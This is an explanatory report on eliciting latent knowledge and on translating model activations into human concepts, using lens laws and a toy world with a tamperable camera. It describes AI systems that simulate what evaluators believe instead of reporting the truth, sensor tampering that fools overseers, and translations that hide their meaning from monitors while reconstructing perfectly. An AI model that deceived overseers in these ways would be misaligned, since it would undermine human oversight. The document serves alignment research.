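# Round-trip guarantees for translating between model concepts and human concepts

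## Model states, human concepts and the map between them

A neural network such as a large language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the last of them into output. Each list, called an activation, holds the network's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. Activations carry rich information about what the network is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't readily understand the raw numbers. People who want to check what an AI system has worked out about the world, beyond what it outputs, need a way to translate its internal states into human terms and to tell whether the translation is good. One natural test is to translate back and see whether the result matches the original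 state.

An ontology is the set of concepts and variables in which an agent models the world, and two agents can predict the same events with quite different ontologies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature through the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces the classical physics in that model, the new ontology may contain no atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. The agent then has to translate its goal from the old ontology into the new one. The overseer of an AI model has a similar problem, translating between a human ontology and the one the model learned.

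Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a model's internal state correspond to given human concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat it as a crucial part of the broader problem of getting a model to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that published their work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

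The running example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and searches for plans whose footage people would rate highly. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce footage that looks perfect. Suppose people think of the diamond's location as one variable, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the model has a variable for every point in space. The translation is then easy to specify, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which human category its coordinates fall under. But this works only because the example stipulates what the model's variables stand for, and a trained network comes without that information.

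How much the two ontologies differ in practice is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues considered a model that works at a lower level than people do, using atoms where people think in solid objects, and one that works at a higher level, predicting society from principles that don't involve anyone's beliefs. They worried most about a messier mismatch that fits neither description, in which part of a network's computation has no short explanation. They suggested this might be true of the language models of 2021 and their successors, and were very unsure whether ontology identification made up half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth of it.

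### The intended map and the indirect map

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had put the mismatch in formal terms earlier in 2021. The human's world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is a space of trajectories, each a history of events in the human's terms, such as a set of solid objects and how they move. P is a probability distribution over those trajectories, combining a prior about how things start (cars are probably on the road) with the laws by which they change. Ω is a space of observations, for instance videos, and the function O gives the observation that each trajectory would produce. Questions get their meaning inside this model: a function Answer takes a question and a probability distribution over S and returns an answer. An idealized human who sees an observation ω updates P on it and reads off the result:

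HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has a world-model of the same shape, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The two models share only the observations. The AI's trajectories may consist of small parts that drift in and out of larger wholes, and "tree" or "cat" need not be among its categories. The intended map c: S′ → S takes each history in the AI's terms to the corresponding history in the human's terms, for example by grouping parts into objects. An honest answer does its inference in the AI's model first and translates afterwards:

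IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

There is another way to get from S′ to S, and it never uses c. Start from the AI's state s′, work out the observation O′(s′) that it predicts, and ask what a human who saw that observation would infer:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The result is a probability distribution over human trajectories instead of a single trajectory. It depends on s′ only through the observation, so c* has to treat two states alike if they predict the same video.

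The intended map and the indirect map give different answers when a camera is hacked. In state REAL′, a cat sits in the room and the camera films it. In state FAKE′, the room is empty and an intruder has fed the camera a video of a cat. A model that predicts the fake video because of the intrusion must represent the intrusion somewhere. The intended map takes REAL′ to a real cat and FAKE′ to a hacked camera. The indirect map starts from the video, which is the same in both states, and gives a real cat each time because people seldom expect a hack. It therefore fails in the cases an overseer most needs to know about. The failures also stop being random once a system selects plans by the answers they produce, because a corrupted camera can show a degree of security that no plan could achieve without tampering.

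### Why the wrong map may be easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues name two kinds of question-answering component. A direct translator implements the intended map, while a human simulator infers what a human would believe from the footage. If people train the component only on situations they fully understand, both kinds give the same answers and earn the same score. If people sometimes mislabel an example, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

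The data doesn't favor either candidate, so the outcome depends on which one the training process reaches more readily. Translation needs only a definition of each human concept in the model's terms, whereas simulation needs an entire human world-model and a procedure for inference in it. However, the complexity of translation grows with the model, while the complexity of simulation depends on the human and stays fixed. If a model computes with solid objects, a short function can count the people in a room. As models move to molecules, then atoms, then fields, that function may get longer at every step, with no obvious limit. In Christiano's formal comparison, both candidates must include most of the AI's world-model, so the result likewise depends on whether c takes more bits to specify than W does, given that W must agree with W′ about the same world.

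He held this conclusion tentatively. Specifying c might also determine most of W, and so save as much as it adds. Computation time is another reason for hope, because a direct translator can reuse the inference the model has already done, while a human simulator has to start afresh. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set on which this advantage would be enough to favor the direct translator.

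A later result does not depend on a premise about simplicity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe training as a causal graph of variables, decisions and rewards. They compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that acts optimally under all conditions is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. The proof assumes that human and agent share the same variables, so the problem arises even without ontology mismatch. The theorem covers only feedback on behavior, which is a good reason to look at activations, where an honest agent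 and a simulator might differ even when their answers agree.

### A world with twelve states

A toy world with 12 states illustrates both maps. The model's state has three variables: whether a cat is present, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and which of three microbe strains (0, 1 or 2) lives in the room. All 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states are equally likely. The camera shows whether the cat is present, but tampering reverses what it shows. The strain does not affect the picture.

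We can read a state in two ways to answer "is there a cat?" The honest reading returns the variable *cat*, while the rival reading returns *cat XOR tampered* (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of *cat* and *tampered* is true.

| Cat present | Camera tampered | Camera shows | Honest reading | Rival reading | States (one per strain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | cat | yes | yes | 3 |
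| no | no | empty room | no | no | 3 |
| yes | yes | empty room | yes | no | 3 |
| no | yes | cat | no | yes | 3 |

The rival reading always matches the picture, so it serves as c* for a human who trusts the camera, even if only partly. Someone who thinks a cat is as likely as not, and puts the chance of tampering at ε, will assign probability 1 − ε to a cat being there after seeing a picture of one, and will answer yes whenever ε is below one half. The true rate of tampering in this world is exactly one half, and at that rate the picture carries no information about the cat.

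The readings agree on all six untampered states and disagree on all six tampered ones. If an overseer labels only states where the camera is sound, both readings will match every label, however many the overseer collects. One tampered state with a correct label would separate them. Christiano and colleagues examined ways to get such labels, for instance by having a person do the tampering and then report it. This method catches a simulator of an ordinary observer, but not one that draws every inference a person could draw from the footage and the actions. The stronger simulator would still miss tampering based on physics no human understands.

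The toy example is easier than the real problem in one respect. Its variables are laid out and named, so the honest reading, which uses one variable, is simpler than its rival, which uses two. The argument that simplicity favors the rival requires a model that spreads "cat" over a great many variables but has the predicted picture readily available at its output.

The microbe strain represents anything the model tracks that the human has no concept for, and neither reading mentions it. Christiano expected even the intended map to leave out such details. His examples ranged from bacteria to tiny machines that could overpower people without being noticed.

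### Round trips and three demands on a translation

A round trip translates a model state into a description in human terms, translates the description back into a state, and compares the result with the original. The phrase "round trip" appears in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a system that turns an activation into English and the English back into an activation.

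Before that system, De Blanc computed a round trip between two hand-built ontologies, in which an agent believes that its corridor has four cells and then learns that it has five. A computer search looked for probabilistic maps in both directions that would let each model simulate the other. On the trip from four cells to five and back, the two end cells returned to themselves with certainty and the two inner cells with probability about 0.85. On the trip from five to four and back, the end cells again returned to themselves with certainty, their neighbors with probability 0.715, and the middle cell with probability only 0.276. When the middle cell didn't return to itself, it almost always went to one of the cells beside it. De Blanc describes both results as close to the identity, though that description fits the middle cell poorly. The agent's goal was still preserved, because the goal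 was to stand at the right-hand end and the end cells always returned to themselves.

If a state returns intact, the description held enough information to recover it. In the twelve-state world, the answer "cat" alone is not enough because six states fit it, but a description that gives all three variables is.

The words must also mean what the reader takes them to mean. If a translator uses "cat" for the output of the rival reading, anyone who takes the word to mean an animal in the room will be wrong in half the states. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect such a shift if the translator from text back to model states follows the same private convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in their own training objective requires the text to have any semantic relation to the activation.

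The last requirement is that the description match what the model computes, which is what "faithful" means here. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation faithful when the role it attributes to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. They imagine an explanation which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about vocabulary may be enough to identify the state, so the state could be recovered just as accurately even if the claim about softening bad news were false. Similarly, a description in the toy world could correctly report the cat but say that it triggers the alarm, when the model actually triggers the alarm in response to tampering.

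Checking faithfulness requires a test other than reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld point to an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found an internal feature associated with Texas, and replaced it with one for California. The model answered "Sacramento", as it should if the feature played the role the researchers had assigned to it. Some claims are easier to check. Denamganaï separates truths that the conversation settles from truths about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. A transcript can refute a false claim about what the user wrote, but it cannot show whether the hint caused the answer.

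### Two fields with little contact

Computer science has a developed theory of bidirectional transformations, which keep two representations of overlapping information consistent when either changes, such as a database and a summary drawn from it. The best-known is the lens, a pair of functions that read the summary from the database and write it back, subject to round-trip laws.

Stevens and Gibbons (2017), in *On Ontologology*, looked for links between this theory and the study of ontologies and found explicit ones "almost absent from the literature". They noted one exception, Andreas Textor's 2012 proposal to use lenses to keep an ontology in step with an external data source. They surveyed engineered ontologies, each a written vocabulary with a set of axioms, and left out those that emerge from machine learning. Tools for matching two such vocabularies rely heavily on comparing text strings,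 but unlabeled activations have no text to compare. A typical match records that "Book" in one ontology is more general than "Monograph" in the other. Stevens and Gibbons remark that the usual case, where two concepts overlap and neither contains the other, seems understudied. A human concept and a learned one are likely to overlap in this way. No published work appears to apply the lens laws by name to ontology identification, so treating a translation of model states as a lens is this report's own interpretation.

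## The lens laws and what each one guarantees

The theory of lenses grew out of a database problem. A database view is a stored query. For example, if a company's database has one table that lists each employee's department and another that lists each department's manager, a view might show only the managers. People often want to edit a view as well as read it. The database must then change to match, and usually many different changes would do. In *Update Semantics of Relational Views*, Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981) asked which of those changes are legitimate.

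They started from two conditions. Consistency requires the changed database to produce the edited view. Acceptability requires the database to stay the same if the edit leaves the view the same. In their example of a bad translation, a request to replace a department's manager also hires one more employee in every department. The translation is consistent because the resulting view of managers is correct. But it isn't acceptable, because if the person to be replaced doesn't manage that department, the view stays the same and the database still gains employees.

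An overseer who reads a description of a model's state, corrects it and wants the state to change to match is in much the same position as the database user. The lens papers discussed below mostly concern databases, documents and numerical programs. The applications to model states are again this report's own.

### Reading, writing and creating

*A Language for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Greenwald, Moore and colleagues, 2003) recasts the problem as one of programming. A lens between a set S of sources and a set V of views has a function get: S → V, which reads a view from a source, and a function put: S × V → S, which takes the old source and a new view and returns an updated source. The put function needs the old source because get usually discards some of the source's information.

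*Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Foster, Greenwald and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with an address book that stores a phone number and a web address for Pat and for Chris. The view shows only names and numbers. A user changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The put function writes Pat's new number beside the old web address and removes Chris's entry. It has no web address for Jo, so it fills in a default.

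Entries like Jo's need a third function, create: V → S, which builds a source from a view alone. Foster and colleagues treat this as writing into a special "missing" source. *Symmetric Edit Lenses* (Wagner, 2014) lists create separately, with its own law, CreateGet: get(create(v)) = v. A create function that returned the same blank source for every view would break this law.

Create builds a source from the view alone, while put also uses the original source. A round trip through create can therefore return every source intact only if no two sources share a view. In the twelve-state world, create might turn "cat" into the state with a cat, a sound camera and microbe strain 0. CreateGet holds, but of the six states whose view is "cat", only that one comes back unchanged. Anthropic's system for turning activations into English rebuilds each activation from the text alone so, read as a lens,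 it has create but no put and is subject to the same limit.

### Four laws and how to break them

**GetPut** is the equation put(s, get(s)) = s. Writing back an unchanged view must leave the whole source unchanged, including the parts the view doesn't show. Greenwald and colleagues give an example that violates this law. Each source pairs a text with a number, and the view is the text. Their put function is put((t, n), t′) = (t′, 0), so every write resets the number to 0. Reading "abc" from ("abc", 1) and writing it back gives ("abc", 0).

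**PutGet** is the equation get(put(s, v)) = v. When it holds, put can't drop any part of what someone has written. Suppose the source is a text t, with get(t) = (t, 0) and put(t, (t′, n)) = t′. This breaks PutGet, because a user who writes ("abc", 1) will then read ("abc", 0), as the source has nowhere to keep the number.

**PutPut** is the equation put(put(s, v), w) = put(s, w), which means that writing v and then w gives the same result as writing only w. A version counter breaks this law. Let put((t, n), t′) return (t, n) if t′ = t, and (t′, n + 1) otherwise. Starting from ("a", 0), writing "b" and then "c" gives ("c", 2), but writing "c" directly gives ("c", 1).

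**StrongGetPut** is the equation put(s, get(s′)) = s′ for every pair of sources s and s′. Under this law, get cannot discard anything, because the view of s′ must be enough to rebuild s′ whatever the old source was. *A clear picture of lens laws* (Fischer, Hu and Pacheco) gives the example of a lens that reads and replaces the first member of a pair, with get(x, y) = x and put((x, y), v) = (v, y). This lens obeys the other three laws but breaks StrongGetPut. Reading 3 from (3, 4) and writing it into (1, 2) gives (3, 2), but the law requires (3, 4).

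GetPut and PutGet together imply a weak form of PutPut called PutTwice, put(put(s, v), v) = put(s, v). By PutGet, the source has view v after the first write, so the second write puts back the same view and, by GetPut, leaves the source unchanged. The two laws do not imply full PutPut, which *How to prove equations using diagrams* (2026) describes as independent of them. The version counter is an example, since it obeys GetPut and PutGet, and therefore PutTwice, but violates PutPut.

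The laws sort lenses into nested classes. A *well-behaved* lens satisfies GetPut and PutGet, and a *very well-behaved* lens also satisfies PutPut. A *bijective* lens satisfies StrongGetPut and PutGet, so its sources and views correspond one to one. The result of put in a bijective lens depends only on the new view, so PutPut also holds.

StrongGetPut isn't enough to make a lens bijective, because it guarantees nothing about views that no source produces. *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws* (Nakano, 2019) gives an example on the integers, with get(s) = 2s and put(s, v) equal to v/2 rounded down. Every source can be recovered exactly from its own view, but a user who writes 3 will read back 2, because no source has an odd view.

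### The laws in the twelve-state world

Each state of the toy world is a triple (c, t, m), for the cat, the tampering and the microbe strain. The honest reading is get(c, t, m) = c. The obvious way to write a new value c′ is put((c, t, m), c′) = (c′, t, m), which changes the cat and leaves the rest. There are few enough states to check every case.

| Law | Cases to check | Cases that hold |
|---|---|---|
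| GetPut | 12 states | 12 |
| PutGet | 12 states × 2 views = 24 | 24 |
| PutPut | 12 states × 2 views × 2 views = 48 | 48 |
| StrongGetPut | 12 states × 12 states = 144 | 24 |
| CreateGet, with create(c) = (c, no, 0) | 2 views | 2 |

StrongGetPut holds only where the two states agree on the tampering and the strain, so the lens is very well-behaved but far from bijective.

Picking out one of 12 equally likely states takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.585 bits. The answer about the cat supplies 1 bit and leaves 6 possible states, so the residue is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. The view therefore omits about 72 percent of the information in the state, even though it satisfies every law required of a very well-behaved lens.

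### Why PutPut splits the source in two

Each answer about the cat has exactly six states behind it, and PutPut makes such equality unavoidable. Take any very well-behaved lens and let S(v) be the set of sources whose view is v. For two views v and w, writing w turns each source s in S(v) into put(s, w), which lies in S(w) by PutGet. Writing v afterwards restores the original:

put(put(s, w), v) = put(s, v) = put(s, get(s)) = s

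The first step uses PutPut, the next uses the fact that s has view v, and the last uses GetPut. The same argument works from S(w) to S(v) and back. The two writes are therefore inverses and pair the members of S(v) and S(w) one to one, so all views have the same number of sources.

We can separate out the complement by choosing any reference view v₀ and labeling each source s with comp(s) = put(s, v₀). The view and the label together determine the source, because put(comp(s), get(s)) = put(s, get(s)) = s. Every label k can occur with every view v, because the source put(k, v) has view v and label put(put(k, v), v₀) = put(k, v₀) = k. A write never changes the label, since put(put(s, w), v₀) = put(s, v₀). The set of sources therefore has the form V × C, where V is the set of views and C is the set of labels. The get function returns the first component, and put replaces it while keeping the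 second fixed.

The converse also holds. If all views have the same number of sources, one can match up the sources behind different views and define put to move between matched sources. A reading can therefore have a very well-behaved put exactly when all its views have the same number of sources.

Bancilhon and Spyratos had already defined the complement as a second view that, together with the first, determines the database. They required that users be able to combine any permitted edits and undo each one. They proved that, under these requirements, a translation of edits is systematic exactly when it keeps some complement constant. The nLab, a reference wiki for mathematics, credits the general result that very well-behaved lenses are product projections to a 2010 paper by Johnson, Rosebrugh and Wood.

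A view can have several complements, and each gives a different put function. Fischer and colleagues describe a picture whose width is the view. One put function keeps the height constant and another keeps the ratio of height to width constant, and both satisfy PutPut. Bancilhon and Spyratos proved that a smallest complement is unique only for trivial views, which either determine the whole database or reveal nothing about it.

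The honest reading of "cat" has this ambiguity, because its complement can be either the tampering flag and the strain, as above, or the camera's picture and the strain. Suppose the state has a cat, an untampered camera and strain 0, and an overseer writes "no cat". If the flag stays constant, the result is an empty room that the camera films correctly. If the picture stays constant, the flag has to flip, and the result is an empty room with a camera that shows a cat. An overseer could use the first write to explore what would happen if the cat had left, and the second to explore what would happen if the footage were fake. Both writes satisfy the lens laws, so an overseer who wants one of them has to specify what stays fixed.

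A well-behaved put function, by contrast, determines its get, so specifying how edits act on a state is a stronger commitment than specifying how to read it. Fischer and colleagues prove the uniqueness of get in two steps. If get₁ and get₂ both form well-behaved lenses with the same put, then get₁(s) = get₁(put(s, get₂(s))) by GetPut for get₂, and the right-hand side equals get₂(s) by PutGet for get₁.

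### When PutPut asks too much

Many natural concepts fail the counting test. In the twelve-state world, suppose the view is the answer to "is something wrong?", with yes meaning that the cat is missing or the camera has been tampered with. Nine states give yes and three give no, so no put function for this view can obey PutPut. For example, start in a state where both faults are present. Writing "nothing is wrong" brings back the cat and repairs the camera. If the overseer then writes "something is wrong", put has no way to determine which faults to restore. A well-behaved put still exists, such as one that always removes the cat in this case.

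The address book breaks PutPut for a similar reason. Only an empty book produces an empty list of names, but a list with one name could come from a book with any web address for that person. If a user deletes Chris and later adds Chris back with the same number, the web address is lost. Writing only the final list would have kept it. Greenwald and colleagues left PutPut optional because one of their most important operations, which applies a lens to every entry of a collection, breaks it. Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Lenses for Partially-Specified States*, report that researchers on view updating consider the law too strong for practical use.

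Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected to requiring that users be able to undo every edit. Dropping this requirement allows other reasonable ways to translate edits. The objection is sound for databases, where some deletions should be final. Losing the ability to undo a change is a bigger problem for an overseer who experiments on a model's state.

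### What a lawful write may destroy

A lens that is only well-behaved offers little protection for the residue. GetPut applies only when the view is unmodified, and Wagner observes that any change to the view, "no matter how tiny, voids all further guarantees". Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020) give an example in which each source pairs an integer with a text, and the view is the integer. One put function replaces the integer and keeps the text. Another does nothing if the integer is unchanged, but otherwise replaces it and empties the text. Both are well-behaved, so a database could lose important records this way without breaking either law.

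The same can happen in the toy world. Suppose put leaves the state alone when the answer about the cat is unchanged, and otherwise sets the new answer, marks the camera as sound and resets the strain to 0. GetPut and PutGet hold in every case, but an overseer who corrected "cat" to "no cat" could erase the model's only record of tampering.

PutPut rules out that function, because writing the old view again must bring back the old source. But PutPut preserves only the total information in the residue, not the individual variables. For example, a put function could raise the strain by one whenever it removes the cat (with 2 wrapping round to 0) and lower it by one whenever it brings the cat back. This function is very well-behaved, even though it changes a variable that has nothing to do with cats.

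Zhu and colleagues propose *retentive lenses* to protect specific parts of the source. Their get function returns a view and a set of links, each connecting a region of the source to a region of the view. After someone edits the view, put takes the links that still apply along with the edited view. A further law, Retentiveness, requires the linked source regions to keep their contents and still correspond to the same regions of the view, although they may move within the source.

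The main example of a retentive lens translates between program text and a simplified form of it. The text can write a negated number with a minus sign, while the simplified form always writes it as a subtraction from zero. If a user swaps the two halves of a sum in the simplified form, an ordinary well-behaved lens could rewrite the negation in the text as a subtraction from zero and lose its comment. A retentive lens with a link for that region must keep both the negation and its comment, and move them to their new place.

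The guarantee covers only the parts that are linked. Zhu and colleagues point out that any well-behaved lens between trees becomes retentive if its set of links is empty, since there is then nothing to retain. For the law to protect parts of a model's state, someone would first have to know which parts should be linked, which is hard when the residue consists of things people have no concepts for. Edit lenses and delta lenses, by contrast, pass along a description of the change instead of only the new view.

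### When each side has something the other lacks

In all the lenses so far, the source determines the view. This works when the view is a summary of a database, but a human ontology need not be a summary of a model's. The model may include microbes that people ignore, and people may also use concepts that have no counterpart in the model.

In Wagner's example, a school's human resources department lists teachers with their salaries, and the principal's secretary lists the same teachers with their rooms. Neither list determines the other, so neither can serve as the source. *Symmetric lenses* (Hofmann, Pierce and Wagner, 2011) develops a kind of lens for such pairs, and Wagner's dissertation extends that work.

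A symmetric lens between X and Y keeps a complement c from a set C, which stores the private information of both sides. It has two functions:

putr: X × C → Y × C

putl: Y × C → X × C

The function putr carries a change from X to Y and updates the complement, and putl does the same from Y to X. The lens also has a starting complement, called *missing*, for when the two sides have no history. The round-trip laws require that sending a result straight back changes neither side and leaves the updated complement as it is. If putr(x, c) = (y, c′), then putl(y, c′) must return (x, c′), and the mirror image must hold for putl followed by putr.

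Wagner's example lists composers with their dates on the left and with their countries on the right. When a user adds Monteverdi, 1567–1643, on the left, putr adds the name on the right with a placeholder for the country and stores the dates in the complement. A user on the right then fills in Italy and corrects a misspelling of Schumann. putl carries the corrected name to the left, takes all the dates from the complement, and stores the new country in the complement.

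Suppose that in the toy world people care who owns the cat, but the model has no variable for ownership. The shared part is whether a cat is present. The complement stores the tampering flag and the strain from the model's side, and the owner from the human side. To translate from model to human, putr combines the model's value for whether a cat is present with the stored owner, and both round-trip laws hold.

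This also exposes a risk that doesn't arise in the one-sided case. The human side would show something like "the neighbor's cat is in the room", but only the cat came from the model. The owner came from the complement or, if nobody had supplied an owner, from a default. The laws don't distinguish content taken from the model from content the translation filled in.

Symmetry made it harder to chain lenses. In an earlier approach, each direction needed the old value on the receiving side, so a chain of two lenses would have needed an intermediate value that had not been stored. Hofmann, Pierce and Wagner solved this by letting both directions share one hidden complement. As a result, some familiar identities hold only up to equivalence, meaning two lenses count as equal if no user could tell them apart from their outputs.

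### What happens to errors in a chain

Translations often go through several stages, for instance from activations to a smaller set of features and from features to words. For ordinary lenses, let get₁ and put₁ connect the source to an intermediate state, and let get₂ and put₂ connect that state to the view. Foster and colleagues define the combined functions as follows:

get(s) = get₂(get₁(s))

put(s, v) = put₁(s, put₂(get₁(s), v))

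Chaining two well-behaved lenses gives a well-behaved lens. Chaining also preserves the very well-behaved and bijective properties when both lenses have them. A write through the chain first updates the intermediate state to match the new view, then updates the source to match the intermediate state.

A learned translation of activations is unlikely to satisfy the equations exactly. Suppose GetPut holds only approximately, so that put₁(s, get₁(s)) lies within a distance e₁ of s, and the second lens has a corresponding error e₂. Writing back an unchanged view then gives an intermediate state that is off by up to e₂. If put₁ stretches differences between intermediate states by at most a factor L, the whole chain obeys GetPut to within e₁ + L × e₂. With two errors of 0.1 and a factor of 3, the bound is 0.4. If there is no such limit L, the chain's error has no bound, however small e₁ and e₂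 are.

PutGet behaves similarly, except that get₂ does the stretching. If the two lenses have PutGet errors d₁ and d₂, and get₂ stretches distances by at most a factor of K, the chain's error is at most d₂ + K × d₁. A translation can therefore score poorly overall even if each stage scores well.

Research on rounding errors has developed this idea furthest. A numerical program is *backward stable* if its output is the exact answer for an input close to the one it was given. *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward* (Zielinski and Hsu, 2026) explains why this property can be lost when one program feeds another. Accounting for the second program's error may require adjusting the intermediate value. The first program's guarantee ensures that a nearby input yields its actual output, but doesn't cover the adjusted value.

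The remedy is a *backward error lens*, which consists of the exact function f, the program that approximates it, and a backward map b that works much like put. Given the original input x and a desired output y, b returns an input for which f gives exactly y. In the version Zielinski and Hsu propose, an (α, β) lens guarantees that if y is within β rounding units of the program's output, then b(x, y) is within α rounding units of x. An (α, β) lens followed by a (β, γ) lens forms an (α, γ) lens, and the combined backward map has the same form as the combined put. Kellison's thesis *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) writes this map as b(x, z) = b₁(x, b₂(p₁(x), z)), where p₁ is the first program.

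These lenses satisfy PutGet exactly for the function f but may violate GetPut by a bounded amount. *Bean* (Kellison et al., 2025) presents a programming language whose type checker adds up the errors. When the program multiplies a two-by-two matrix by a vector, each matrix entry picks up two rounding units, one from a multiplication and one from an addition.

Error bounds in *Bean* can simply be added because its lenses may not magnify distances. This condition excludes the square root, since changing a square root by a small percentage requires changing its input by about twice that percentage. Zielinski and Hsu's looser definition allows square roots, but the bound grows faster. Allowing an adjustment of up to β rounding units in the output requires allowing one of up to 2β + 2 in the input. Three square roots in a row therefore need a bound of 14 rounding units, while three additions in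 a row need only 3.

### Several views of one source

Errors can also conflict when two readings share a source. *Bean* illustrates this with ax² + bx, where x occurs twice. The rounding errors in ax² and bx may require different adjustments to x, so a single adjusted x may not account for both. Adjusting a and b instead of x avoids the conflict in this example.

Shared sources can break PutGet even without rounding. Matsuda and colleagues consider a source of 5 that appears in two views, giving (5, 5). A user changes the first copy to 7, giving (7, 5). The sensible new source is 7, but its view is (7, 7), so the user does not read back what they wrote. Human concepts often overlap in this way. If an overseer changes "there is a cat in the room" to false, "there is an animal in the room" may have to change too.

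One response is to replace PutGet with a weaker law, WeakPutGet, which requires only that put(s, get(put(s, v))) = put(s, v). The view may come back altered, as long as writing the altered view into the original source gives the same result. The copying example satisfies this law. However, Matsuda and colleagues object that it doesn't preserve what the user wrote and doesn't carry over to chains of lenses. Diskin (2019), in *General supervised learning as change propagation with delta lenses*, lets the system amend the view after a write and proves that this relaxed form of PutGet does carry over to chains. Quotient lenses instead relax the laws by ignoring differences that someone has declared irrelevant.

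Matsuda and colleagues prefer to make the edit more precise. Their lenses accept partially specified views, so a user can write "7 in the first copy, anything in the second". The result (7, 7) fully satisfies that request. A request for 7 in the first copy and 5 in the second fails, because no source can satisfy both. When an overseer corrects a model's state, such a failure would be useful because it would show that the overseer had treated two concepts as independent when the model represents both with one variable.

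## Why a perfect round trip does not fix meaning

The lens laws limit how a description and a state can fit together, but they place no limit on what the words in the description refer to. In the toy world, the rival reading answers "is there a cat?" with *cat XOR tampered*, which always matches the camera's picture. It has a put function too:

put((c, t, m), v) = (c, c XOR v, m)

Suppose the room is empty and the camera has not been tampered with. When an overseer uses this function to write "yes, there is a cat", the function makes "cat" true by changing the camera flag. It leaves its complement unchanged, which is whether a real cat is present and which microbe strain there is. The overseer gets an empty room and a tampered camera that shows a cat.

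The rival reading satisfies all three laws. For GetPut, writing back the current answer sets the flag to c XOR (c XOR t), which is t. For PutGet, the new answer is c XOR (c XOR v), which is v. PutPut holds because the result depends only on the latest answer and on c and m, which writes don't change. The rival passes the same 12, 24 and 48 checks as the honest reading, and it satisfies StrongGetPut in the same number of cases, 24 out of 144. The create function is also the same for both, because it builds states with a sound camera, and the two readings agree on those states.

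This lens, the honest one, and the counts below are original to this report. A yes/no reading has a very well-behaved put exactly when it answers yes in six of the 12 states and no in the other six, and 924 readings do. Suppose people correctly label all six untampered states. Then 64 readings fit the labels, one for each way of answering in the six tampered states. All 64 have a well-behaved put, and 20 have a very well-behaved one. PutPut therefore removes 44 readings, but the 20 that fit the labels and satisfy all three laws include both the honest reading and the rival. A correct label for one tampered state would cut the 20 to 10.

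Testing writes may not help either. The rival has a second lawful put, which keeps the camera flag and changes the cat: put((c, t, m), v) = (v XOR t, t, m). When the camera is untampered (t = 0), this put gives the same result as the honest one. An overseer could therefore try every read and write in the untampered states and find no difference.

### Relabelling the texts

A yes/no answer discards most of the state, but even a description detailed enough to recover everything does not settle what its words mean. Denamganaï proved that reconstruction scores cannot detect a private convention. The proof concerns systems in which a verbalizer, AV, writes a text for each activation and a reconstructor, AR, turns the text back into an activation. A reconstruction score is any score that depends on the pair only through AR ∘ AV, which means applying AV and then AR.

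Let σ be a bijection on the texts, a rule that exchanges texts for one another without ever merging two of them. Change the verbalizer so that it writes σ(z) wherever it used to write z, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes σ before it does anything else. The new round trip is

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ (σ⁻¹ ∘ σ) ∘ AV = AR ∘ AV

so every reconstruction score stays the same. That is the whole proof.

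For example, suppose a system describes three states correctly and recovers each one perfectly, and σ then shifts each text by one place.

| Model state | Original text | Text after relabelling | State recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat present | "The cat is in the room" | "The room is empty" | cat present |
| room empty | "The room is empty" | "The camera is compromised" | room empty |
| camera compromised | "The camera is compromised" | "The cat is in the room" | camera compromised |

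Reconstruction is still perfect, but every text is now false. In the state that matters most, an overseer reads that the cat is in the room. Three texts can be relabelled in six ways. One leaves all three texts correct, three leave one correct, and two leave none correct. A relabelling picked at random therefore leaves one text in three correct on average, the same as pure guessing.

The rival reading of "cat" can be a relabelling of this kind. Suppose the description of a toy state gives all three variables, and σ replaces (c, t, m) with (c XOR t, t, m). The description still determines the state, but "cat" now refers to what the camera shows. The 12 full descriptions have 12! (about 479 million) relabellings. If people check the descriptions of all six untampered states and find them correct, 6! = 720 relabellings remain, including σ.

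Denamganaï pairs this result with one about readers. Monitorability, in this setting, is how well a reader of the text can rank a true account of the model above false ones. Write J_M(AV) for the score of a reader M with a given verbalizer, and M ∘ σ for a reader who takes each text z to mean what M takes σ(z) to mean. Then

J_M(σ ∘ AV) = J_{M∘σ}(AV)

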